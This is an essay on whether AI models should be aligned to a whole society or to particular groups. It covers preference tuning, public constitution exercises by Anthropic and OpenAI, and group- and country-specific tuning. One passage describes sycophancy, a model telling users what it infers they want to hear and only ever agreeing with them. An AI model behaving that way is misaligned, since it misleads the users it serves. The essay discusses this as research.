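# Aligning AI to a Whole Society or to Its Groups: Social Division, Loss of Diversity and the Balance Between Them

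## What it means to align a model to everyone or to a group

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a large amount of writing. Before releasing a model in a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, developers train it further so that it behaves as people want it to, a process researchers call alignment. But people disagree about immigration and abortion, about what counts as an insult and about how blunt good advice should be, so a developer has to decide, on purpose or by default, whose wishes the model will follow. The developer can train the model toward a common target, which is a single set of values drawn from, or meant for, a whole population. Alternatively, the developer can train the model, or one mode of it, toward a group target, which is the values of a particular demographic, national, cultural or political group.

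### How preference tuning works

Most of the human judgment that shapes a model's manner and opinions comes from preference tuning, which trains the model on people's judgments of which of two or more answers is better. OpenAI set the standard method with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. Second, the contractors ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how much the contractors would like an answer and gives the prediction as a single number. Third, the first model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided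 by a score) made high-scoring answers more likely.

Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference tuning alongside two other kinds of training. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. No program can check an answer about abortion, so training on contested subjects relies heavily on preferences. Lambert also describes direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

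Each answer's reward is a single number, so disagreement among raters shows up only as a smaller gap between two answers' rewards. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the reward. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the fitted gap is about 0.4, whether the other 40 were careless or belonged to one community with a settled view.

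The last step can then magnify the gap. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and the strength of the penalty, β, sets how far a small difference in reward carries: in the ideal solution, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Take a model that began by giving A and B equally often. With β at 1 it ends up giving A 60% of the time, as the raters would. With β at 0.1 it gives A about 98% of the time. A modest majority has become near-unanimity, though nobody decided that the minority should vanish. (How far real models narrow in this way is a matter for measurement.)

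### Where the question of whose choices enters

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group of people, not to "human values" in any broader sense. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, they had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, so the data does not record much of the disagreement. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and decided hard cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from customers, whom the company had drawn from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

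That was a small project in 2022, but influence over a model still passes through the same kinds of people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes annotators whose judgments stand in for human preferences, and managers and clients who choose which values the annotators should reward. End users have little say over the design. Other people are affected by the system without ever using it, such as patients whose doctor takes notes with it.

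Language models now do some of the judging alongside human raters. In this AI feedback, which Lambert describes, the model sometimes applies written principles, as in Constitutional AI. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, object that principles fixed in advance bypass human disagreement. Such principles do shift the choice from the raters to the drafters, but an outsider can read and dispute a published principle, which isn't feasible with 33,000 rankings.

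Users also supply judgments, by clicking a thumb up or down or by choosing between two answers. According to Lambert, some developers train on these clicks and others only use them to compare models. When a model learns from its own users, they collectively influence how it behaves. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) finds that simulated feedback from politically different audiences can make initially identical models diverge.

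Even after the raters are chosen, someone must decide how to handle their disagreements. Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of model answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and found that raters differed on about 85% of the items. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. When the researchers tuned separate models on different groups' ratings, the models trained on liberal, White and female raters scored between 3.4 and 5.0 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than those trained on conservative, Black and male raters, respectively. The method of handling disagreement had a stronger effect, with keeping every rating reducing toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on the majority verdict.

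Agreement within each group was low (0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so "the conservative view" or "the women's view" in this experiment is a loose average. A drop in toxicity also does not show whether any group would be better represented.

The remaining choice is how much weight to give each group. Suppose three equal-sized groups score answer A at 9, 9 and 1, and all score answer B at 6. The average favours A, by 6.3 to 6, but a rule that counts only the lowest score favours B, by 6 to 1. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives a family of formulas in which one parameter, aversion to inequality, shifts the result from the average to the worst-off group's score. Neither the data nor the algorithm determines this parameter, so people have to choose it. Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested giving more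 weight to a minority's raters when a text affects that minority most.

### Humanity, nations, groups and individuals

A model can be aligned to all of humanity, to a single user, or to a group in between. These groups differ in what their members have in common as well as in size. A nation includes people with all kinds of political views. Members of a demographic group, such as women over sixty, share an attribute but not necessarily opinions. A political group is defined largely by shared opinions, so its members already agree on much before a model is trained on their preferences.

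The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates the question of what a model should do with disagreement from the question of whose judgments define success, which researchers often conflate. Those judgments can be those of an aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup. The survey treats the individual as a related but separate case. Adapting answers to one user is personalisation, and a system may predict that user's tastes perfectly without representing anyone else's.

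The share of a population that gives some answer is the average of its groups' shares, weighted by each group's size. A model can therefore match the population as a whole while misjudging every group within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large, favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gives the correct overall support of 50%, but is off by 60 percentage points on each group. Aligning a model to narrower groups leaves fewer survey respondents behind each estimate, which makes it more tempting to fill the gaps with assumptions about what those people think.

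### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might handle disagreement. One of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, whether the city should expand its car-free streets, can illustrate all three.

An *Overton pluralistic* model shows the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the ideas the public regards as acceptable. If asked about the streets, the model would set out the case for a broad expansion, for an expansion with exemptions and for leaving access as it is. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and doing this badly produces false balance, in which a fringe claim gets as much space as a well-supported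 one.

A *steerable* model adopts a perspective on request. If a user asks it to put access for people with limited mobility first, for example, it reasons consistently from that priority. The new answer must follow faithfully from the perspective, not just differ from the old one. Developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and a crude label can reduce a varied group to a stereotype.

Under *distributional* pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as people in a reference population do. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change (invented figures), the model gives those answers in those proportions when asked many times. This is useful to researchers who want to simulate a survey, but less useful to a resident who asks once, because they may get only one view with no sign of the others. The model also reproduces common opinions whether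 or not they are harmful, and it needs a reference population, which a chatbot with users all over the world may not have.

The three can conflict, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that one model may be unable to satisfy them all. For example, an answer that lays out every position on car-free streets is not the answer a typical resident would give.

### One model for many views, or many models for many groups

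Sorensen and colleagues wrote their definitions for "a single model or system", but others use "pluralistic" more loosely. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defines pluralistic alignment as handling several value systems within one AI framework, yet one advance it describes combines several specialised language models. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the steerable form to organisations, each with its own decision policy for a model to follow. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that averaging everyone's preferences seems democratic but smooths over legitimate differences between groups. It also accepts that developers could pool feedback in ways that preserve disagreement, which would not require separate models.

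In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once. They suggested models that developers could condition on a group's preferences, and different models for groups with different values. They warned that such models might still affect the wider society.

The word "pluralistic" therefore covers both an assistant that shows every resident the same three positions on car-free streets and a city in which drivers and cyclists each consult their own assistant. These are close to opposites for anyone worried about social division. "Pluralistic alignment" is best reserved for the whole research programme, of which training to group targets is only one part.

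### The dilemma

Rozado (2025) tested the political leanings of 20 conversational models in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American conservative think tank. He compared their wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified the leanings of their policy proposals, measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures, and gave them political-orientation tests. Most leaned left, to varying degrees. The models date from 2024 or earlier, the standpoint is mostly American, and another language model classified the answers for every measure except the comparison with Congress. Models that had not yet been tuned leaned less. Rozado suspects that tuning may amplify a slant, but he notes that untuned models often write incoherently, which could hide an existing slant.

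He then argues about effects on society that he did not measure. If most systems share one slant, society may drift toward a single set of views and lose some of its capacity to solve hard problems, or it may split between people who accept AI output as authoritative and people who regard it as a tool of manipulation. If systems instead become politically diverse, as cheaper tuning makes likely, users may choose those that confirm what they already believe, and polarisation may deepen.

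Rozado proposes a restrained common target: developers should train models for factual accuracy and take no side on lawful questions of value that divide people along party lines. They should also disclose their models' leanings, and independent organisations should monitor them. Neither political camp would have much reason to leave a system that kept to this. But someone must still decide which disputes concern facts and which concern values, and the range of lawful opinion varies by country. Törnberg and colleagues similarly argue that training on feedback pooled from all groups leaves open whose preferences define the shared target.

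### Fragmentation is not polarisation

Rozado's fear about differing slants concerns both how AI models answer and how people use them. Fragmentation occurs when groups rely on AI answers that differ systematically from one group to another. It can arise between models, when conservatives use one company's product, progressives use another's, and the two products answer differently. It can also arise within one model that adapts to each user. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on examples that stated the user's party, then asked them the same questions under each party label. Mistral-7B gave different answers under the Democratic and Republican labels to roughly 19 to 24% of the questions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for only 3 to 4%. They ran this exploratory test once per model, so it shows that this behaviour is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is.

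Fragmentation inside a model is harder to notice, because two neighbours with the same app have no reason to suspect that it answers them differently. It also overlaps with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what it infers they want to hear. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that preference tuning itself encourages sycophancy, and that a model which represents many views across a population can still fail an individual user by only ever agreeing with them.

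Polarisation, by contrast, means that groups of people move further apart in their opinions (ideological polarisation) or come to dislike each other more (affective polarisation). Fragmentation does not necessarily cause it, because people who receive different answers may have disagreed just as much before, or may pay the answers little attention. Polarisation can also happen without fragmentation. In Rozado's split between people who trust AI and people who do not, for example, the cause is a single slant shared by every system. Showing that users are moving apart therefore requires studying the users, not just measuring a gap between two models. Most such studies concern American Democrats and Republicans, and their results may not carry over to nations or to demographic groups.

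## The case for one common target

A few companies that nobody elected make the AI assistants that people in many countries now consult about their health, work and politics. Supporters of a common target conclude that everyone affected by such a system should have a say in its principles, and that people should be able to accept those principles even when they dislike a particular answer.

Citizens also need some common ground when they argue. Two neighbours who disagree about the minimum wage can have a useful argument if they have the same employment figures and agree on what counts as evidence. If each has an assistant that selects the figures their own side prefers, they will argue about the figures instead. A common target would still leave them free to disagree about the wage. Under Rozado's proposal, for example, AI systems would be accurate about facts and restrained about values.

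A common target can protect dissenters inside a group, and this is the hardest argument for supporters of group targets to answer. A woman in a strict religious community might ask an assistant whether she may leave a violent husband. An assistant trained faithfully on her community's majority view might tell her to stay. Under common rules, it would tell her what the law says and where she can find help, whatever her neighbours think. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that "resist aggregation". On that view, the woman's claim would stand however many of her neighbours were content for her to stay.

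### Agreement without a shared philosophy

The difficulty is that people disagree about morality, often deeply. The American philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), treated such disagreement as permanent in free societies and asked how people could still share fair institutions. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same political principles for their own reasons. A Catholic may support freedom of worship because she thinks coerced faith is worthless, while an atheist supports it because he thinks the state should not judge religious matters. Rawls distinguished this consensus from a truce, which people keep only while they are too weak to win. People who believe in the shared principles keep to them even after gaining power.

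Public reason is Rawls's companion idea about how citizens should argue. When they settle constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, they owe one another reasons that people of other faiths and philosophies could reasonably accept. These reasons can draw on widely accepted facts and uncontroversial scientific findings, but cannot rest on one church's authority alone.

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applies this thinking to AI. He thinks theorists' central task is to find fair principles that people endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. He doesn't think the task is to find the true moral theory and program it into machines, because programming in even a correct theory would let some people impose their views on others. A convinced utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, can therefore object to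 building utilitarianism into everybody's assistant.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) takes up Gabriel's idea of a "global overlapping consensus", meaning principles that the wide range of people affected by AI could endorse. It says deep and inclusive discussion must come first, because people have a right to speak about what affects them, and because nobody knows the whole truth, so a narrow group of drafters will probably miss something. It also reports that existing ethics guidelines for AI tend to converge on values such as transparency, fairness and privacy. This is weak evidence of consensus, since two governments can both endorse "fairness" and mean quite different things by it.

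Rawls exempted churches, clubs and universities from public reason, leaving them free to argue in their own terms. Anyone who applies his idea to an AI model therefore has to show that the model resembles a public institution more than a private association. That resemblance is plausible for an assistant that a benefits office uses, or for the default behaviour of a product whose users hold all kinds of beliefs, but much less so for a tool that a Catholic publisher offers its subscribers.

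### Why a consensus is not an average

Averaging combines people's preferences as they stand, so enough support can outweigh any objection. An overlapping consensus, by contrast, includes only principles that each reasonable party can accept.

Suppose that 60% of people want an assistant to call abortion permissible and 40% want it to call abortion wrong. An assistant trained on the majority's preference would call it permissible, a verdict the other 40% reject. But both sides might accept an assistant that states the law correctly, presents each side's reasons as that side would put them, and gives no verdict. This rule settles how a shared assistant should treat people who disagree, not whether abortion is wrong, so it is not a midpoint between the two preferences.

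Gabriel objects to relying on preferences on the grounds that a record of people's choices cannot by itself establish what an AI system ought to do, because people can be mistaken about what is right. A developer who infers values from behaviour must still decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel or unreasonable.

Gabriel also doubts that engineers can first solve the technical problem and later load in whatever values society chooses. Reinforcement learning maximises a numerical total over time, which resembles utilitarianism. Rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a total, and he thought it might be difficult to guarantee them in a system guided mainly by optimisation. The standard training method is therefore better suited to averaging than to the kind of agreement he wants. Written principles, which people can debate before training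 begins, partly solve this problem.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to get such principles from the public. The team came from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's form of AI feedback, which uses a written list of principles called a constitution.

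The team recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. They could not match on race because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants then used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all those available if there were fewer, before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

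The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. One statement they dropped was that the AI should report illegal activity, because a change to the constitution could not give the model the means to do so. This was sensible on technical grounds, but it also removed a policy question from consideration.

Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and the researchers ranked the 275 statements by a score that multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement. If 95% of one group and 30% of a group half its size support a statement, about 73% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.29. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar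 statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

Participants agreed more than American politics might suggest. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues infer that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, since people can agree that an assistant should be respectful or unbiased and still disagree about whether a given answer is either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

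About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Next, the team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. The two models did about equally well on a broad test of knowledge (72.3% for the public's model, 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. Their scores on harm differed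 by 22 points, just enough for statistical significance. However, the paper calls the scale "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, so it is unclear which model did better.

The political results matter most for choosing between a common target and group targets. Huang and colleagues compared each model's answers to opinion-survey questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The public's model did not move toward either end. It matched every group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. It was more forthcoming on questions of evidence. For example, it explained at length why the Moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

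Participants had asked for impartiality, and an impartial assistant will not answer surveys as voters do. The lower match would be a failure for a developer who wanted the model to mirror American opinion. The pattern is close to the ideal of public reason, with firm answers where the evidence is good and restraint on contested values. However, it comes from one pair of 2023 models and one country, and nobody directly measured whether the models followed their principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

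### What OpenAI asked and what it changed

OpenAI began with concrete answers instead of general principles. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

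Participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different things from a model. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and gave their reasons, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared the two rankings.

The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation and that a different model might rank the answers differently. The 80% figure therefore measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules, and is weaker evidence of whether people would approve of the rules themselves.

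Where participants and the Model Spec diverged, OpenAI looked for changes that would close the gap. A model proposed new wording and tested whether it improved agreement, and separately a researcher read participants' responses and drafted changes. The researcher saw that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, its existing product plans and risks that the survey could not reveal.

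OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives the wording of one change the company adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. The new rule keeps the ban on such manipulation and allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party. The change clarifies the old rule more than it reverses it.

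OpenAI did not adopt two more consequential requests. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also wanted erotica for consenting adults. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says OpenAI rejected both requests because of the risks, but according to OwnYourAI, the second matched what the company already intended, and it deferred the request until it had done more work on safeguards.

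OpenAI had a reasonable case for caution. Participants judged answers one at a time and did not have to consider what would happen if millions of people used the same permission at once. Someone who likes a well-aimed campaign letter may not support automated political targeting. But the exercise was a consultation in which the public gave advice and OpenAI made the decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy.

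OpenAI has since tried to record more of people's reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) paired contested prompts with explicit scoring criteria drawn from participants, so that readers can inspect why a crowd preferred an answer. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers had held back. Recording criteria comes closer to Gabriel's concern with principles than recording rankings alone, but a criterion that predicts people's choices may still be one that others could not accept.

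### Do such exercises confer democratic legitimacy?

*Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that recent collective AI alignment projects remain "theoretically fragile and democratically suspect". Its COMAL framework analyses them by criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. The paper also argues that there are vastly more possible versions of "pluralistic" values than developers usually recognise.

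The two exercises show why the objection is strong. The organisers decided who counted as the public, which meant Americans who already knew something about generative AI in one case and people who could read English in the other. They also used different measures, and votes on general statements brought out agreement while rankings of specific answers exposed disputes about sex and politics. For aggregation, Huang and colleagues admit that their cut-off had no "true" reference point. They took the number 95 from Anthropic's constitution, and a different number would have produced a different document. The developer, or a team that included its staff, made each of these choices.

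*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. This is only partly right, because the score that Huang and colleagues used lets strong dissent in the smaller opinion group block a popular statement. But this protects only groups that the software detects, and it detected two. People with a rare disability or members of a small religion would be scattered across both groups and could lose every vote without affecting the score much.

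*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds clear evidence that major companies have explored democratic alignment but little sign that they have meaningfully adopted it. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, before publishing an 84-page constitution for Claude in January 2026. One of the reviewers, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said that Anthropic had been open that this was not a constitution "flowing from the governed" (Harvard Gazette, *One effort to safeguard humanity*, 2026). Such reviewers can improve a text, but they do not represent the people who will use the model.

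A defender of the common target can concede most of this. The best reply is that the objection applies to how companies have run these exercises, and that training to group targets would face it too. Someone would still have to decide who speaks for women, Muslims or conservatives, how to question them and what to do when they disagree. Ali and colleagues found low agreement within the groups they studied. A developer who builds ten group models has to defend these decisions for each one, and dissenters in each group may have no common rules to appeal to.

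For now, the realistic alternative to a flawed public exercise is a document that the company's staff write with advice from people they select. A public exercise at least leaves evidence that outsiders can use against the developer. Huang and colleagues released their voting data and code, so a critic can change the cut-off and see which principles drop out. OpenAI released its participants' responses. Publication makes the developer's choices easier to contest, though it does not amount to consent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* treats alignment as a continuing problem of governance, in which affected communities need ways to challenge decisions.

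Other proposals would take the main choices away from developers. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. The first council would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. Later councils could keep, amend or replace them. A federal agency would vet the submissions and help compile the training materials for the council. Developers that wanted federal contracts requiring such a constitution would have to train a model on one of the three.

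*Living constitutions* (2026) focuses instead on sovereign models, which a country develops for its own public purposes. It argues that a public mandate gives their constitutions a legitimacy that commercial AI lacks, and proposes repeated rounds of drafting, testing, criticism and revision. Revision matters because a consensus can go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) found in simulations of personal assistants that alignment which does not adapt can hold people to values that no longer suit their circumstances. A national constitution also narrows the common target from humanity to one country, and its legitimacy depends on how that country governs itself, since a government that silences its critics could follow the same procedure and present the result as the people's will.

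A smaller reform, which needs no new institution, would be to show a representative group the complete rules, with examples of the answers the rules produce and the best objections to them, and ask whether its members accept them as rules for everyone. Developers could use this to test Gabriel's standard, that people endorse the principles on reflection. OpenAI did not check with participants that its final proposals reflected what they meant, and Huang and colleagues asked people to vote on separate statements, not on the finished constitution.

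## The case for aligning models to particular groups

Nobody has trained a model on everyone's judgments. InstructGPT's contractors and the participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public exercises stood in for everyone else. Supporters of group targets think the result shouldn't be called "common" because it reflects only a few people's judgments. They would rather developers say whose values a model follows and let other groups have models that follow theirs.

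### Whose opinions general-purpose models reflect

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence for this complaint in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They compared the probabilities that language models gave to each answer on multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed from the groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and matched people over 65 and widowed people especially badly. Tuning on human feedback shifted models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, and asking a model to answer as a member of some other group helped only a little. The tuned models' views resembled those one might expect of the raters who gave the feedback, but this did not prove that the raters caused the shift, because nobody had trained the same model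 with different raters.

Those models are long out of date, and later work complicates the explanation. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined seven openly available reward models, the programs that score answers during preference tuning. She had each one score every possible answer to a survey question, converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the public's answers. The seven models ranked groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). They most closely matched Southerners with little formal education, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that models turn out liberal because liberal graduates rate the answers.

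Part of the explanation may be technical, because a reward model that gives several answers similar scores produces evenly spread percentages, which match a divided group better than a united one. Groups with more extreme politics did rank low. Whatever the cause, the models consistently favoured some groups, and Elle found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could correct this.

The mismatch is also international. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and found that models matched opinion closely, or even too closely, in a few countries and poorly in most. Writing the prompt in the language of a country's questionnaire moved the answers towards opinion in that country more effectively than existing methods. But *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that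 models built for particular regions often write the local language well and still reflect American values.

Impartiality is less useful to someone who wants advice, though a defender of the common target can reply that an impartial assistant is not supposed to match opinion polls. Agarwal and colleagues describe a Brazilian factory worker who asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. A useful answer has to weigh her job and her family's income against solidarity with her coworkers, not just list these considerations, and people in different places weigh them differently.

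### The same answer, judged by different people

Raters also disagree about qualities that sound neutral, such as whether an answer is toxic or considerate. Ali and colleagues showed American and German participants answers from the same pool, so differences in topic could not explain differences in judgment. An uncensored model wrote the answers, which ensured that some were objectionable. Each participant scored five answers for five qualities on a five-point scale.

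Men found the answers less toxic than women did, and 20.9% less stereotyped. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware and 58% more sensitive than White participants did. Participants in their fifties found them 40.6% less helpful than the youngest participants did. A developer who hires mostly young liberals as raters will therefore get that group's idea of consideration and helpfulness, even if nobody mentions politics.

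Ali and colleagues then tuned seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. The resulting models differed in consistent but narrow ways, having picked up specific judgments rather than a group's whole outlook. For example, models trained on women's ratings were less toxic but no different in emotional awareness.

This experiment supports group targets less strongly than it first appears to. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, did all the scoring, and it gave higher marks for emotional awareness to models trained on liberals' ratings. But conservatives and liberals had already disagreed about which answers were emotionally aware, so a single judge could not be neutral between them. A better test would be whether conservatives prefer the model trained on conservatives' ratings.

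Keeping every rating produced the largest gains in the experiment, and it also did not require separate models. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity almost as much, while using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by about a sixth as much. Ignoring minorities made the results worse, but a developer could avoid most of that loss by pooling feedback.

### Traditions and the power of developers

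Pooling gives people a fair share of influence over a general assistant, which cannot satisfy those who want a different kind of assistant. An Orthodox Jewish student may want a study partner that reasons within Jewish law, treats its authorities as binding and can identify which questions are open. A general assistant can summarise that law accurately for outsiders, but the student needs one that can argue within it. There seems to be little reason for Rawls's exemption for churches and universities to end when they use software.

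The philosopher Charles Taylor gave another reason to take such wishes seriously in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992). He argued that people form their sense of who they are partly from how others see them, so a society that shows a group a demeaning picture of itself can do its members real harm. An AI assistant could present such a picture many times a day by treating one culture's habits as normal and another's as exceptions to explain.

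The remaining argument concerns power. Ali and colleagues observe that small groups of developers often define what counts as aligned. If every assistant is aligned to the same target, a mistake in it affects everyone, and so does any pressure that a government or an owner puts on the developer. People who can move to a system with different values have some protection, much as readers do in a country with many newspapers. The comparison is plausible, but evidence that choice among AI systems restrains developers is lacking. Choice also protects people less if the alternatives are built on the same model. A newspaper can hire its own reporters, but most groups cannot afford to build a large language model and have to adapt someone else's.

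### How to train a model for a group

The most direct way to adapt a model is to tune a separate copy on each group's judgments. Developers usually save money with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the general model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that they can switch on or off. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes OpinionGPT, which has one adapter for each demographic profile. Its makers trained the adapters on Reddit forums where users question a particular kind of person. This text is inexpensive to collect, but the adapter for old people learns only from those who use Reddit, who may not be typical of old people in general.

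Tuning a model separately for each group requires many judgments from every group. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) presents a method designed to need only a few. It adds a small network to the general model and trains it on many groups in turn, giving it a handful of each group's known preferences and having it predict the others. Once trained, the network can estimate a new group's preferences from a few examples without further training, and those estimates can guide the general model's answers. The method assumes that new groups resemble those in the training data, so it is probably least reliable for the groups that general models already represent worst.

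In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Feng, Sorensen and colleagues surround a large general model with small models, each trained on writing from one community. The small models comment on each question, and the general model uses their comments in one of three ways, which correspond to the three kinds of pluralism. It can summarise all the comments to show the range of views, rely on the community model that best fits a perspective the user has asked for, or combine answers in proportion to each community's share of the population. A community missing from the system can train its own small model and add it without retraining the large one. The community controls what its model contributes, although the general model still writes the final answer.

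### Training for countries

Agarwal and colleagues provide the most detailed test of separate tuning for nations. They took the questions about what people ought to do from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. For each person and topic, a language model generated situations in which someone asks for advice, with one reply that fitted the person's survey answers and another that did not. This produced about 500,000 pairs of replies. When the team checked 50 examples by hand, 98% were faithful to the survey, with occasional errors such as a cannabis shop in Japan.

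The team tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models against GLOBE to avoid reusing the survey they had trained them on. GLOBE is a study of managers in 62 societies that scores each society from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, such as deference to hierarchy and concern for the future. The tuned models answered 900 everyday dilemmas, another language model scored the answers on the same scale, and the team measured their average distance from each country's GLOBE scores.

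Tuning reduced this error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the untuned model the user's country reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%. Two other base models tuned for Brazil improved by only 6% to 7%, so the size of the gain depends on the starting model.

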